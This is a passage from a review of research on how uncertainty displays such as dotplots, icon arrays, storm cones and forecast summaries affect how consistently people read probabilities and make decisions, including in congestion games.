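where logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Readers are unbiased if *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. Because the display can affect both equations, the model can show that one display gives more consistent answers than another even if their average errors are the same. Other terms allow for differences between people and between questions.

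Answers near 0% or 100% have less room to vary, so the researchers compared displays at a true chance of 50%. A beta distribution with mean *m* has variance *m*(1 − *m*)/(1 + *φ*), where a larger *φ* means more consistent answers. A standard deviation of 11 percentage points at 50% implies a *φ* of about 20. With the same *φ*, the standard deviation at 90% would be 6.6 points.

These are the estimates at 50%, with a last column that shows what they could mean for a choice:

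| Display | Standard deviation of readings | Ratio to 20 dots | Ratio of variances | Readings below 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dots | 11 points | 1 | 1 | 18% |
| Density plot | 13 points | 1.15 | 1.3 | 22% |
| 100 dots | 13 points | 1.18 | 1.4 | 22% |
| Stripes | 16 points | 1.44 | 2.1 | 27% |

The standard deviation is 1.15 times as large with a density plot (95% interval 1.04 to 1.26), so the variance is about 1.15² = 1.3 times as large. Kay and colleagues' summary gives 1.15 as the reduction in variance, but it is the ratio of standard deviations.

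The last column assumes that readings follow a bell curve around 50%. If riders should go early whenever the chance of an early bus is above 40%, those who read it as less than 40% will wrongly go late. The variance of all riders' choices would be 0.15 with 20 dots and 0.17 with a density plot, a modest difference. Nobody answered the same question twice, so the experiment could not directly measure how much one person's answers to the same question vary.

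Kay and colleagues argue that consistency matters more than bias here, as long as the bias is small. On average, people slightly overestimated the chances with all four displays. A rider who always reads a 6% chance of missing the bus as 10% will miss fewer buses than expected and can learn to go a little later, but a rider who reads it as 2% one day and 15% the next has no steady error to correct. Even a steady error could take a long time to notice, though, since over 100 trips the rider would miss about six buses instead of the expected ten. The argument also holds only if the bias stays the same from one forecast to the next.

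Twenty dots probably worked better than 100 because people can recognize a group of up to about four objects without counting (subitizing), and the columns of a 20-dot plot are rarely more than five dots high. With 100 dots, people apparently gave up counting and judged the area, as they would with a density plot. People were also more confident with 20 dots, and this was the only display for which more confident answers tended to be more accurate, though the correlation between confidence and error was weak (−0.18). They rated the density plot as more attractive than the 20-dot plot (66 versus 43 out of 100). Most of those who commented doubted that they could use any of the displays while walking to a stop.

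### Forty bus decisions

Fernandes and colleagues tested whether more consistent readings lead to better decisions. Their analysis covered 408 people, who each used one of ten displays for up to 40 paid decisions about when to reach a bus stop. One display gave only a point estimate. Three were text messages stating a 60%, 85% or 99% chance that the bus would come at a given time or later. The others were an interval plot, a density plot, a density plot with its middle half marked, a flipped cumulative plot, and dotplots with 20 and 50 dots.

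In one scenario, people earned 14 coins for each minute at a festival and each minute at home afterwards, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. If they missed the bus, they had to wait for a later one. Suppose the first bus's arrival time follows the bell curve in the earlier example and the next bus comes at minute 30. Staying one more minute at the festival earns 14 coins and avoids losing 14 at the stop, but missing the bus costs 28 coins for every minute until the next one. At minute 5.4, the next bus is 24.6 minutes away, so staying longer pays only if the chance that the first bus comes in the next minute is below 1/24.6, or about 4%. The chance rises above 4% at that point, so minute 5.4 is the best time to arrive at the stop, with a 6% chance of missing the bus. In the brunch scenario, a minute at home earned only 8 coins, so the best time is minute 4.9, with a 4% chance of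 missing the bus.

By the last decision, people who saw the 50-dot plot made choices whose expected payoff was 97% of the best possible, 5 percentage points higher than for people who saw only a point estimate. Their choices were also more consistent, with a within-person standard deviation of 3 percentage points, compared with 7 for the point estimate. The 20-dot plot and the cumulative plot worked nearly as well as the 50-dot plot. The cumulative plot did better than the density plot, although designers often consider cumulative plots too difficult for the public.

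Much of this advantage came from practice. After each decision, people learned when the bus had come and how many coins they had won. Over the experiment, the average score with the best displays rose by about 5 points and its standard deviation fell by about 4. People who saw the point estimate or the 85% message hardly improved. A rider who checks an app twice a day would take almost three weeks to make 40 decisions, usually with a different reason for travelling each time.

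The 60% and 99% text messages did nearly as well as the 20-dot plot, but the 85% message did little better than the point estimate. The 99% message and the 20-dot plot gave about the same average score, but the standard deviation was 1.3 points higher for the message. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may treat 85% as near certainty and that the 60% message may have made them more cautious. They don't expect 60% or 99% to beat 85% in general, because a message with only one probability suits only some payoffs. In the festival example, a rider does best by accepting a 6% chance of missing the bus, so they have to guess a time between those in the 85% and 99% messages.

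These scores measure the quality of decisions, so different departure times can produce similar scores. In the festival example, arriving a minute too early costs about 6 coins and arriving a minute too late costs about 7, so someone who alternates between minutes 4.4 and 6.4 gets nearly the same score each time.

Scores also have less room to vary as they approach 100%. An average of 92% with a standard deviation of 7 points, roughly the result for the point estimate, implies a *φ* of about 14 in the beta distribution. If the average rose to 97% and *φ* stayed the same, the standard deviation would fall to 4.4 points. By this rough calculation, more than half of the 4-point reduction could come from people choosing better on average.

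### Good estimates and good decisions

The bus experiments suggest that displays that help people read probabilities also help them decide, but the two experiments had different participants. In *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020), the same people did both tasks, and the best display for estimating was not the best for deciding.

Participants managed a fantasy sports team and saw the distribution of its predicted score with and without a new player. They first estimated how many times out of 100 the team would score more with the player than without. They then decided whether to pay $1 million for the player. The team would win $3.17 million if it scored enough, and it had a 50% chance of doing so without the player. Paying was worthwhile only if the player raised that chance by more than 31.5 percentage points (1/3.17), to above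 81.5%. In this experiment, that meant the team had to score more with the player at least 74 times out of 100.

The analysis included 622 people. Each used one of four displays: 95% intervals, density plots, 20-dot quantile dotplots or hypothetical outcome plots (HOPs). Each display appeared with and without a line marking the average, which made eight designs. People saw eight effect sizes, with narrow distributions and with wide ones on the same axis.

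People underestimated the effect with every display. Without marked averages, their estimates were off by a mean of 8.6 percentage points with dotplots, 12.4 with density plots, 14.0 with HOPs and 14.8 with intervals. Marking the averages made very little difference to these errors.

Kale and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to people's decisions. The chance of hiring the player is 1/(1 + exp(−(*a* + *bx*))), where *x* is the strength of the evidence in the player's favour. Bias is how far the point where people hire half the time (*x* = −*a*/*b*) lies from the break-even point. Sensitivity depends on the just-noticeable difference, which is the extra evidence needed to raise the chance of hiring from 50% to 75% and equals ln(3)/*b*. The slope *b* corresponds to *k* in the logit choice rule, so a smaller just-noticeable difference means more consistent choices.

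When the distributions were narrow and had no marked averages, people's decisions had almost no bias on average. When the distributions were wide, people were willing to hire the player at about a 72% chance of winning, which is 9.5 percentage points below the break-even point. At 72%, hiring is worth 0.72 × 3.17 − 1 = $1.28 million on average, while declining is worth $1.59 million. Marking the averages added roughly 2 percentage points to the bias in both cases.

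The just-noticeable difference was smallest for dotplots with averages and largest for HOPs, but the two thresholds differed by only about 1 percentage point in the chance of winning. Kale and colleagues doubt that this gap matters in practice. The choice of display therefore clearly affected how well people estimated the effect but hardly affected how consistently they decided.

Density plots without averages led to the least biased decisions overall, although dotplots had given the best estimates. One possible reason is that people used different shortcuts for the two tasks. A line on the chart marked the score needed to win, and 36% of those who described their strategy judged how much of a distribution lay beyond it. This helps with the hiring decision but does not directly show how often one score would beat the other. People may also weigh a probability differently when they act on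 it than when they report it. They could win money for good decisions but not for good estimates, which complicates the comparison.

Many people judged the effect by the distance between the distributions. A player who improves the team's score 74 times out of 100 moves the average by about 3 points when the distributions are narrow and by almost 10 when they are wide, so the same improvement looks about three times as large to someone judging by distance. This is a problem for the argument that people can adjust to a steady bias, because the bias changed with the width of the forecast. Someone who had learned to correct for it with wide distributions would overcorrect with narrow ones.

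Of the 442 people who gave usable descriptions of their strategies, 62% mentioned distance but not the width of the distributions, and only 8% said they took the width into account. Overall, 29% changed strategy during the experiment, ranging from 21% of dotplot users to 40% of HOP users. A person who changes strategy may answer the same question differently the second time, which adds to within-person variance. However, some people changed strategy because the averages appeared or disappeared halfway through the experiment.

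### Misreading a forecast and misusing it

People may choose badly because they misread a display or because they don't know what to do with a correct reading. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, separate these errors by comparing people with an imaginary rational agent who faces the same task and payoffs. The rational baseline is the agent's expected score without the display, when the agent knows only how often each situation comes up. The rational benchmark is the agent's expected score with the display. The difference between the two scores is the value of the information.

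In their example, the forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation may be 2, 3, 4 or 5°C with equal chances. Leaving a car park unsalted costs 100 points if it freezes, and salting costs 10 points if it doesn't. Salting is therefore better when the chance of freezing is above 1/11, or about 9%:

| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Average loss if unsalted | Average loss if salted |
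|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.6% | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| 3°C | 4.8% | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| 4°C | 10.6% | 10.6 | 8.9 |
| 5°C | 15.9% | 15.9 | 8.4 |

Without the display, the agent knows only that the chance of freezing averages 8%, so it never salts and loses 7.96 points a night. With a display that shows the standard deviation, the agent salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69 points a night, a reduction of 2.27. A display of the forecast low alone would not reduce the loss, because it would look the same every night.

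Suppose manager A can't tell a forecast with a standard deviation of 3°C from one with 4°C. The two chances average 7.7%, so A sensibly leaves the car park unsalted on both kinds of night. Manager B reads every chance correctly but salts only when it is above 15%. Both managers therefore salt only when the standard deviation is 5°C, and both lose 6.09 points a night, 0.40 more than the benchmark. A loses the extra points by misreading the forecasts, and B by using a poor decision rule. A clearer display could help A, but B needs to know the break-even chance.

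When people make identical decisions, a researcher needs another measure, such as their estimates of the chance of freezing, to tell them apart. But Hullman points out in *Why Evaluating Uncertainty Visualization is Error Prone* that the way researchers ask for probabilities can add noise. She recommends asking for counts, such as how many times out of 100, which has made answers less noisy in other research. She also warns that a shortcut can look like understanding if it happens to give the right answer. Someone who compares only the averages will do well whenever large differences are also reliable, so an experiment needs some cases in which large differences are unreliable.

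The benchmark also shows why a score such as 97% of optimal needs a baseline. If each night in the salting example began with 100 points, the rational agent would keep 94.3 on average with the display and 92.0 without it, so a manager who ignored the forecast would score 97.6% of optimal. Fernandes and colleagues' result can be compared with that of their point-estimate group, but not with the score of someone who never looked at the app. When Wu and colleagues applied their method to the bus decisions and the fantasy sports task, they found sources of loss that the original analyses had not fully addressed.

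### Do the results apply to other tasks?

A more recent experiment found a task on which quantile dotplots do badly. Fygenson and colleagues showed 808 people the distributions of two chemicals in seawater, one above the other, and asked which chemical was more likely to be at or below a marked concentration. People could also answer that neither was more likely. One distribution always had a standard deviation of 5, and the other had 2, 3, 4 or 4.5. The researchers compared density plots, quantile dotplots with 20 dots, and croissant charts, which are density plots cut into equally likely vertical slices with a dot in each.

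The 20-dot dotplots did best in most comparisons. When all the charts had the same height and the standard deviations were 3 and 5, the odds of a correct answer were about ten times as high with dotplots as with density plots. When the standard deviations were 4.5 and 5, the odds were about a third as high with dotplots as with density plots, and dotplots did worse than every other chart.

A display can make people more consistent without making them more accurate. Suppose two distributions have the same average and the mark is 5 units above it. The chance of a value below the mark is 87% with a standard deviation of 4.5 and 84% with a standard deviation of 5, but both plots have 17 of their 20 dots below the mark. People who count correctly will find a tie and all give the same wrong answer. In the experiment, 68% of dotplot users said they counted. Counting does reveal larger differences.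 With a standard deviation of 3, the chance is 95% and the plot has 19 dots below the mark. Fifty dots would separate the first two distributions by one dot, but would take longer to count.

Dots can also mislead people about the values between them. Hullman's blog post *Subtleties of discretized density plots* gives the example of a 20-dot plot with no dots between 13 and 14. A value in that range is still possible, because each dot near the edge represents a 5% probability spread over a wide interval, but a reader who takes the gap literally would rule it out. Hullman also worries that viewers may mistake the dots for real observations and overestimate how much data the forecaster has.

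Zhao and Berger note that designers have fewer options when a forecast covers several quantities, because the display has to show both the data and their uncertainty. Even displays of one quantity may need new tests when the forecast covers several days. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes an experiment in which people see a series of these forecasts and decide after each one whether to turn off an electrical circuit. Each person sees some forecasts alone and others with a statement that expert forecasters have high or low confidence in them. Earlier research with single distributions suggested that such statements can make people more cautious, and the experiment tests whether they do the same for forecasts over time.

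Kale (2025) argues in *Toward a Logic of Generalization about Visualization as a Decision Aid* that differences in payoffs matter as much as differences in data. Payoffs determine which probability a person needs, so a display that helps people read a probability in one setting may not help them read a similar one elsewhere, as researchers often hope it will. A bus rider needs the chance that the bus has already gone, while a team manager needs the chance of winning with a new player. Their available actions also differ, because the rider chooses a time and the manager chooses yes or no. Kale therefore warns against directly comparing results, even from experiments that all ask people whether to pay for an improvement.

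Fernandes and colleagues told people the payoffs, which they had set after asking ten regular riders how much money would compensate them for being late. According to Kale, visualization researchers more often leave the payoffs unspecified. People outside the laboratory also often have to judge the payoffs for themselves. Kale suggests that when people are unsure of the payoffs, they tend to fall back on a default choice. If they all have the same default, their choices may agree even when the display is poor. A quantile dotplot could bring people's probability readings closer together but leave their choices as far apart as before if their defaults differ.

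## What has risk communication found about how far readers disagree?

Official forecasts often reach the public as words, pictograms or maps. Researchers in risk communication have tested all of these, but many of their experiments measure only how a format changes the average answer. The average and the amount of disagreement among readers can each change without the other.

### Probability words

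The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, describes many of its conclusions with words such as "likely" and "unlikely". Its reports define each word as a range of probabilities, but newspaper readers may never see these definitions. Readers' interpretations of the words vary widely. Chinese readers' interpretations vary more than British readers' and are further from the IPCC's definitions.

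Budescu (2016), a psychologist who advised the IPCC on communication, recommended putting numerical ranges beside the IPCC's probability terms. He and his colleagues had tested this on 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Lay readers who saw only the words took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. With the ranges added, readers distinguished the terms better, and their interpretations were closer to the IPCC's definitions and more alike across languages.

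That last result concerns disagreement between groups, but readers of the same language may still differ a great deal. Suppose "likely" means 75% on average to readers of one language and 60% to an equal number of readers of another, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points within each language. The standard deviation across all the readers is √(15² + 7.5²) = 16.8 points. If printing the range made the two averages equal and changed nothing else, the overall standard deviation would fall only to 15 points.

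The shift towards 50% is in readers' average answer, and very different sets of answers could produce it. If the IPCC means 90% and readers' answers average 70%, every reader may have answered 70%, or half may have answered 90% and half 50%.

Even readers who accept a printed range can disagree about what to do. Budescu gives the example of a scale on which "likely" normally means 60–85%. Suppose two town councils will each build a flood wall if the chance of severe flooding is above 80%. One takes "likely" to mean 70% and the other 83%, so only the second builds, even though both readings are within the range. Budescu wanted authors to be free to print a narrower range, such as "Likely (65%–75%)", when the evidence allowed it. With that range, neither council would build, but they could still disagree if the threshold for building were 70%.

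### Icons in a block or scattered

An icon array shows a risk as a proportion of marked figures, which can be placed in sequence or scattered. In *Effect of arrangement of stick figures on estimates of proportion*, Ancker, Weber and Kukafka (2011) gave 165 people ten seconds to estimate the proportion in each of six unlabelled pictures, three with the marked figures in sequence and three with them scattered at random. The average estimates were fairly good, but individual estimates varied a great deal, and more so when the figures were scattered. People also overestimated more with scattered figures, except when the proportion was near 50%.

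More than a quarter of the participants confused two pictures whose proportions differed by 11 percentage points. If the pictures had the same arrangement, this suggests that individual readers judge inconsistently, because someone who always guessed ten points too high would still put them in the right order. If a person's errors on the two pictures are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of *s* points, the chance of reversing the order is Φ(−11/(*s*√2)), which reaches 25% when *s* is about 11.5.

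Xiong, Sarvghad and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Perceptual Biases in Icon Arrays*, showed 49 students 132 grids of 100 squares for one second each. The grids covered 22 proportions in six arrangements. The researchers reported a standard error for each average, and since each average included about 1,000 answers, the standard deviation of the errors was roughly 32 times as large:

| Arrangement of the filled squares | Average error | Approximate standard deviation of errors |
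|---|---|---|
| From the top down | −0.2 points | 3 points |
| Alternate rows | −0.2 points | 4 points |
| Diagonal | −0.9 points | 6 points |
| From the centre outwards | +1.9 points | 7 points |
| From the edge inwards | −3.0 points | 8 points |
| Random | −1.9 points | 8 points |

A grid filled from the top is easy to read because each full row is 10%. Grids filled from the edge produced about as much variation in estimates as random ones, so scattering isn't the only cause of variation. These standard deviations combine disagreement between students, inconsistency within each student, and biases that depended on the proportion. With random grids, for example, students guessed too low near 40% and too high near 80%. Each student saw every grid only once, so the experiment could not separate these sources.

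The true spread was probably larger. Xiong and colleagues discarded the 5% of answers with the most extreme errors. In two later experiments with 800 people each, they dropped every answer that was off by more than 15 points, which removed 12% and 11% of the data. This is reasonable when looking for common biases, but it removes the answers that differ most from the rest.

Students were most confident about grids filled from the top or in rows and least confident about randomly filled ones. More confident answers tended to be more accurate.

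### Showing that chance decides who is affected

Designers scatter icons to show that we may know how many people will fall ill but not which ones. Some journalists do the same for elections with a "risk theatre", a seating plan in which each seat is randomly given the colour of one of the two candidates. The reader imagines buying a ticket and finding out on arrival which colour their seat is.

In *Representing randomness in the communication of individualized cancer risk estimates*, Han, Klein and colleagues (2012) tested whether displays that show randomness change how people feel about their own risk. In an online experiment, they showed 225 adults aged 40 or older estimates of an individual's risk of colorectal cancer. Showing randomness made people feel more uncertain about the risk, and a display that kept changing had the largest effect. The formats' effects differed significantly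 only among people low in optimism.

This is a shift in how uncertain people felt on average, and people can feel less sure without changing their estimates. But the effect depended on optimism, so the display must also have changed how much their uncertainty differed. Whether those differences shrank or grew depends on who felt more uncertain to begin with.

Unlike a hypothetical outcome plot (HOP), a moving icon array adds no sampling error that could make viewers disagree. If nine of 100 icons are coloured in every frame and only their positions change, all viewers see a 9% risk however long they watch. Scattered icons are still harder to count than icons grouped in a block.

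The evidence that such animations help people is mixed. *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics* describes a larger experiment, with 3,630 adults, in which coloured rectangles appeared one at a time. Someone with a 30% risk waited 30 times as long for the display to finish as someone with a 1% risk. When the rectangles appeared in random positions, people's perceived risk matched their estimated risk more closely. However, the review *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* found no sign across studies that animated randomness helped health communication. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of patient decision aids, also concludes that showing randomness has no significant effect on perceived risk. These findings are about averages, so they don't show whether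 individual readers reacted in opposite ways.

In focus groups that Han ran with 48 American adults, described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people were more worried by a risk of "somewhere between 5% and 13%" than by a risk of 9%, but some were less worried and others didn't mind either way. In a follow-up experiment, a range in text raised average worry and a range on a bar graph lowered it. A further experiment found no significant difference between text alone and text with a graph. A format that worries some people more and others less could widen the spread of worry without changing the average.

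A survey about childbirth, *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?*, reports how much readers differed, but only in how well they thought they had understood, and readers who all feel that they have understood may still have understood different things. For a risk of 0.4 in 100, the median rating was 8 with words and 9 with pie charts. The middle half of the ratings ran from 4 to 9 with words and from 8 to 10 with pie charts. For a risk of 2 in 100, ratings were closer together with 100 figures than with ten, perhaps because 2% of ten figures is only a fifth of one figure.

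### Storm cones and possible paths

Hurricane maps often show a cone that contains some fraction of the storm's possible paths, usually with a line down the middle. Other maps draw several individual paths. *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts*, by Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, summarizes several experimental results on these maps, all of them shifts in average judgements. Boone and colleagues found that residents were more inclined to evacuate if they lived inside the cone. Ruginski and colleagues found that people expected more damage when the cone was wider, apparently because they took uncertainty about the path as a sign of a stronger storm. People shown separate paths expected less damage and perceived less uncertainty. Padilla and colleagues similarly found that people took the paths as limits on where the storm could go.

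The edge of a forecast cone can lead people to see a gradual change in risk as a sharp line between safety and danger. Suppose the point where a storm will cross a straight coast follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 miles, and the cone contains two thirds of the possible crossing points. The edge is then about 48 miles from the centre. A town 45 miles from the centre is inside the cone and has a 26% chance that the storm will cross within 25 miles of it, while a town 52 miles from the centre is outside and has a 23% chance. If people treat the edge as the limit of danger, everyone in the first town will evacuate and everyone in the second will stay, even though the two towns face almost the same risk.

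A map of separate paths has no edge, but a single line on it can have a similar effect. If a designer draws ten random paths from the same forecast, there is a 42% chance that at least one will cross the coast within 5 miles of the first town. Residents who react to a line over their homes would be alarmed by some of these maps and reassured by others. With 50 paths, more than nine maps in ten would have a line that close to the first town. But 42% of the 50-path maps would also have a line over a town 100 miles from the centre, where the storm has only a 6% chance of crossing within 25 miles.

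### Separate forecasts or one summary

During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 20 teams sent forecasts to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which published them both separately and as a summary based on their medians. In an April 2021 study of 309 adults, Yang and colleagues compared these displays. Each participant advised imaginary friends on whether to send their child back to school. The friends had a threshold of 300 new cases per 100,000 people, so participants did not need to apply their own attitudes to risk.

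Some participants first saw ten forecasts, each with its own range, some saw the summary, and some saw both. They then gave a range that they thought had a 95% chance of containing the next week's figure. The table shows the midpoints of these ranges and the advice, with a last column for the variance that the advice implies:

| First display | Average midpoint | Standard deviation of midpoints | Advised going to school | Variance of advice |
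|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate forecasts | 385 | 361 | 37.5% | 0.23 |
| Summary | 331 | 249 | 49.0% | 0.25 |
| Both | 344 | 331 | 55.4% | 0.25 |

The standard deviations measure disagreement between readers. The variance of the midpoints was about twice as large with separate forecasts as with the summary, but the advice was split almost evenly in every group. Some of the disagreement came from confusion, since 19% of participants gave at least one answer that contradicted another. Yang and colleagues tested whether the averages differed, but not whether the standard deviations did. The average midpoints did not differ significantly, but people who saw separate forecasts gave ranges that were on average 158 cases wider than those from people who saw the summary.

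Two of the ten forecasts had unusually high upper limits, and Yang and colleagues think these outliers caused the difference. The forecasts had similar lower limits, and so did people's answers. The outliers could also explain the greater disagreement if some readers gave them a lot of weight and others ignored them.

People who had seen one display then saw both. Those who started with the summary widened their ranges, and the standard deviation of their midpoints rose from 249 to 289. Those who started with the separate forecasts narrowed their ranges, and the standard deviation fell from 361 to 285. But their advice hardly changed. After everyone had seen the same information, 36.5% of those who started with the separate forecasts advised going to school, compared with 47.1% of those who started with the summary and 55.4% of those who saw both from the beginning. So if a website shows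 visitors different pages first, they could still give different advice after reading everything. These results don't measure how inconsistent individual readers are, because the display had changed by the time people answered again.

Even with a common threshold, people disagreed about what to do. Among those who first saw the summary, 67.3% thought the figure would probably be above the friends' threshold of 300, yet 49.0% advised going to school. These shares add up to 116.3%, so at least 16% must have thought the threshold would probably be crossed and still advised going. Better agreement about the forecast would not have removed that part of the disagreement.

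In a second experiment, 316 people saw the ten forecasts in random order, sorted by best guess or sorted by the width of their ranges. Sorting by width made the outliers stand out, and people who saw that order gave ranges averaging 839 cases wide, compared with 657 for random order. This time people advised on whether to vaccinate a child against flu, and 92% to 98% of each group recommended it. Almost everyone expected the number of cases to be above 300, so readers could differ by hundreds of cases and still give the same advice.

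The separate forecasts made people see more uncertainty in the first COVID-19 experiment, while separate storm paths had made people see less. This may be because each COVID-19 forecast had a wide band around it, whereas a storm path is a thin line that seems to rule out the places on either side.

### A confidence statement beside a forecast

Forecasters may doubt a forecast for reasons that its probabilities don't reflect, such as a model that ignores the season. In the first circuit experiment in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, 296 people chose whether to turn off a circuit, which would cut power, or leave it on and risk strong winds starting a fire. A correct decision earned 5 cents, turning the circuit off cost 2 cents, and leaving it on lost 10 cents if the wind went above 50 mph. If *p* is the chance of such a wind, turning the circuit off earns 5*p* − 2 cents on average and leaving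 it on earns 5 − 15*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 35%.

When the forecast chance was 25%, a statement that experts had low confidence in the forecast multiplied the odds of turning the circuit off by about 1.8. At 50% and 75%, it multiplied them by about 0.7 and 0.6. So the statement made people more cautious when leaving the circuit on was the better choice, and less cautious when turning it off was better. A statement of high confidence made little difference except at 95%, where it multiplied the odds of turning the circuit off by 1.7.

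The experiment measured shifts in choices and did not compare how far people disagreed, but such shifts would often divide a group more evenly. Suppose that without any statement, 30% of people turn the circuit off at a 25% chance and 80% at a 75% chance. The same changes in the odds would bring these shares to about 44% and 70%, raising the variance of the choices from 0.21 to 0.25 and from 0.16 to 0.21.

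The researchers did not specify how much low confidence should change the decision, so it is hard to say whether people overreacted. One reader might treat a doubtful 25% as 40% and turn the circuit off, while another might ignore the statement of low confidence and leave it on. Readers would have less to guess if the forecaster could include the doubt in the probability itself.

Two further experiments, with 314 and 312 people, added symbols to the text or showed the experts' confidence only through the look of the forecast band. Most of these designs affected choices much as text alone did. People associated a red, yellow and green scale with danger more than with uncertainty, which could itself cause disagreement. For example, if the chance of a strong wind is 75%, a reader who thinks red means doubt has a reason to leave the circuit on, while one who thinks it means danger has a reason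 to turn it off.

### Speech, text and charts

Stokes and colleagues gave the road-salting decision to 109 people, who each received forecasts for 12 nights as speech, text or charts. For each format, the researchers estimated the temperature at which people were equally likely to salt or not. This temperature was within about 0.15°F of the best switching point with charts and text, but about 0.5°F too low with speech. The forecasts had a standard deviation of about 1°F, so listeners were evenly split when the chance of freezing was about 50%, although salting was worthwhile above 33%.

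Listeners nevertheless gave the forecasts the highest trust ratings, and they usually played the recording only once. People who read text decided about as well as people who saw charts but were less confident in their decisions. Adding words such as "might" and "could" to the text had no detectable effect on decisions, nor did adding them to the speech along with pauses and more slowly spoken numbers.

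These results are all shifts in the average. People's choices vary most at the temperature where they are evenly split, so changing the format moved the temperature at which they disagreed most. The results don't show whether people disagreed more overall. But people can disagree because they received the same forecast in different formats. With a forecast of 32.2°F, most people who heard it would leave the roads unsalted, while most who saw it on a chart would salt them.

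## What changes when the result depends on what other viewers choose?

When road managers decide whether to salt on a winter night, one manager's choice doesn't change the temperature, so it doesn't affect how well another's turns out. But beaches and roads get worse as more people choose them. Economists call this kind of situation a congestion game. In a congestion game, a forecast of where people will go can change where they go, and everyone may end up worse off if they all respond the same way.

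### Two beaches

Kayongo, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Visualization Equilibrium*, asked people to choose between two locations, such as two beaches. If *x* is the share of people who choose A, everyone at A gets 40 − 30*x* points and everyone at B gets 20 + 60*x*. The average payoff is

*x*(40 − 30*x*) + (1 − *x*)(20 + 60*x*) = 20 + 80*x* − 90*x*².

| Share at A | A pays | B pays | Average payoff | Variance of choices |
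|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 15% | 35.5 | 29 | 30 | 0.13 |
| 2/9 (22%) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.17 |
| 4/9 (44%) | 26.7 | 46.7 | 37.8 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |

When 2/9 of people choose A, both beaches give the same payoff. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. The average payoff is higher when 4/9 choose A, but then each person at A could get about 20 points more by moving to B. If enough of them moved, B would become more crowded and the average would fall back towards 33.3.

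Suppose a display shows 15% of people at A. A looks better by 6.5 points, so each viewer's best response is to choose A. If everyone does, each gets 10 points, the lowest average possible. The distribution shift, which is the gap between the behaviour a display predicts and the behaviour that follows from showing it, is 85 percentage points, even though every viewer has read the display correctly and chosen the option it showed to be better. If the display had raised the share at A only from 15% to 30%, the average payoff would have risen from 30 to 35.9 points, so people in this game do better when they don't all respond alike.

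### How can a group reach a 2/9 split?

Kayongo and colleagues describe two ways that 2/9 of a group's choices could be A. The same 2/9 of people could always choose A while the others always choose B, or everyone could choose A with a probability of 2/9. The variance of choices is 2/9 × 7/9, or about 0.17, in both cases, but in the first it comes entirely from differences between people, and in the second entirely from variation in each person's own choices. A display that shows 22% choosing A looks the same in both cases.

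Randomizing slightly lowers the group's average payoff, because the share at A then varies from day to day. The loss is 90 times the variance of that share, or about half a point for 30 people and 2.6 points for six.

Researchers have to follow individuals to find out how a real group divides itself. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) followed 12 groups of 18 people, mostly students, who each chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2*n* on the main road and 12 + 3*n* on the side road, where *n* was the number of people who chose that road. In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and six take the side road.

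The average number of people on the side road was almost exactly six, but the number varied until the end, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9 depending on the group. If everyone had randomized with the probability that makes the two roads equally good, the standard deviation would have been 2.0, not far above that range. Individual choices fit randomization much less well, because it would have led about 7.8 people to change roads each round, but only about 4.5 did.

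Many of these drivers followed habits instead. Four never changed roads. Of the others, 44% tended to change after a bad trip, and 14% tended to change after a good one, perhaps because they expected a good road to attract a crowd. The remaining 42% showed no strong pattern. Earnings were lower among drivers who changed roads more often.

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found similar differences between people in 12 groups of 20, who chose between two identical roads in each of 40 rounds. On average, people took the road that had been less crowded in the previous round 51% of the time. If everyone had shared the same tendency, chance would have produced a standard deviation between people of about 9 percentage points, but it was 25 to 27 points. People who favored the previously emptier road in the first half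 of the session usually did so in the second half too. By a rough calculation, lasting differences between people account for a fifth to a quarter of the variance in their choices. The rest is variation within each person's choices, including their reactions to earlier trips.

### Private and public displays

People may respond differently to a forecast of others' choices if they know that others can see it too. Kayongo and colleagues tested this online with 606 people and analyzed data from the 400 who passed the attention checks. Some saw static bars showing how many of 30 earlier players had chosen each location. Others saw a hypothetical outcome plot (HOP), in which each frame showed a newly drawn set of 30 choices. The displays showed between 10% and 50% of players choosing location A.

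Each person saw these shares in two blocks of decisions. In the private block, the researchers said that nobody else could see the display and that payoffs would depend on earlier players who had chosen without it. In the public block, payoffs depended on other people using the same display.

When a display is private, the best response is to choose the location it shows to be better, because nobody else can react. Yet 25% to 40% of people did not choose that location, depending on the share shown. Making the display public lowered the odds of choosing it by 33%, and using hypothetical outcome plots (HOPs) instead of bars lowered them by 29%.

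These are odds ratios, not ratios of probabilities. In the baseline case of Kayongo and colleagues' statistical model, people had about a 60% chance of choosing the location shown as better, or odds of 1.5 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.67 gives 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. The probability falls by a sixth, although the researchers describe people as only two thirds as likely to choose that location. By the same calculation, HOPs would reduce the 60% to about 52%.

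Kayongo and colleagues expected HOPs to make other people's reactions harder to predict, so that making the display public would matter less. The odds ratio for the public display was 1.13 times as large with HOPs as with bars, which is in the direction they expected. But the 95% interval ran from 0.91 to 1.39, so there could easily be no difference.

The strategies people described don't explain why HOP users chose the better-looking location less often. With public displays, 53% of HOP users said they simply followed the display, compared with 42% of bar users. Some HOP users may have followed the few frames they remembered. If the true share at A is 20%, A is the better choice, but 39% of frames show at least seven of the 30 players there, which makes B look better.

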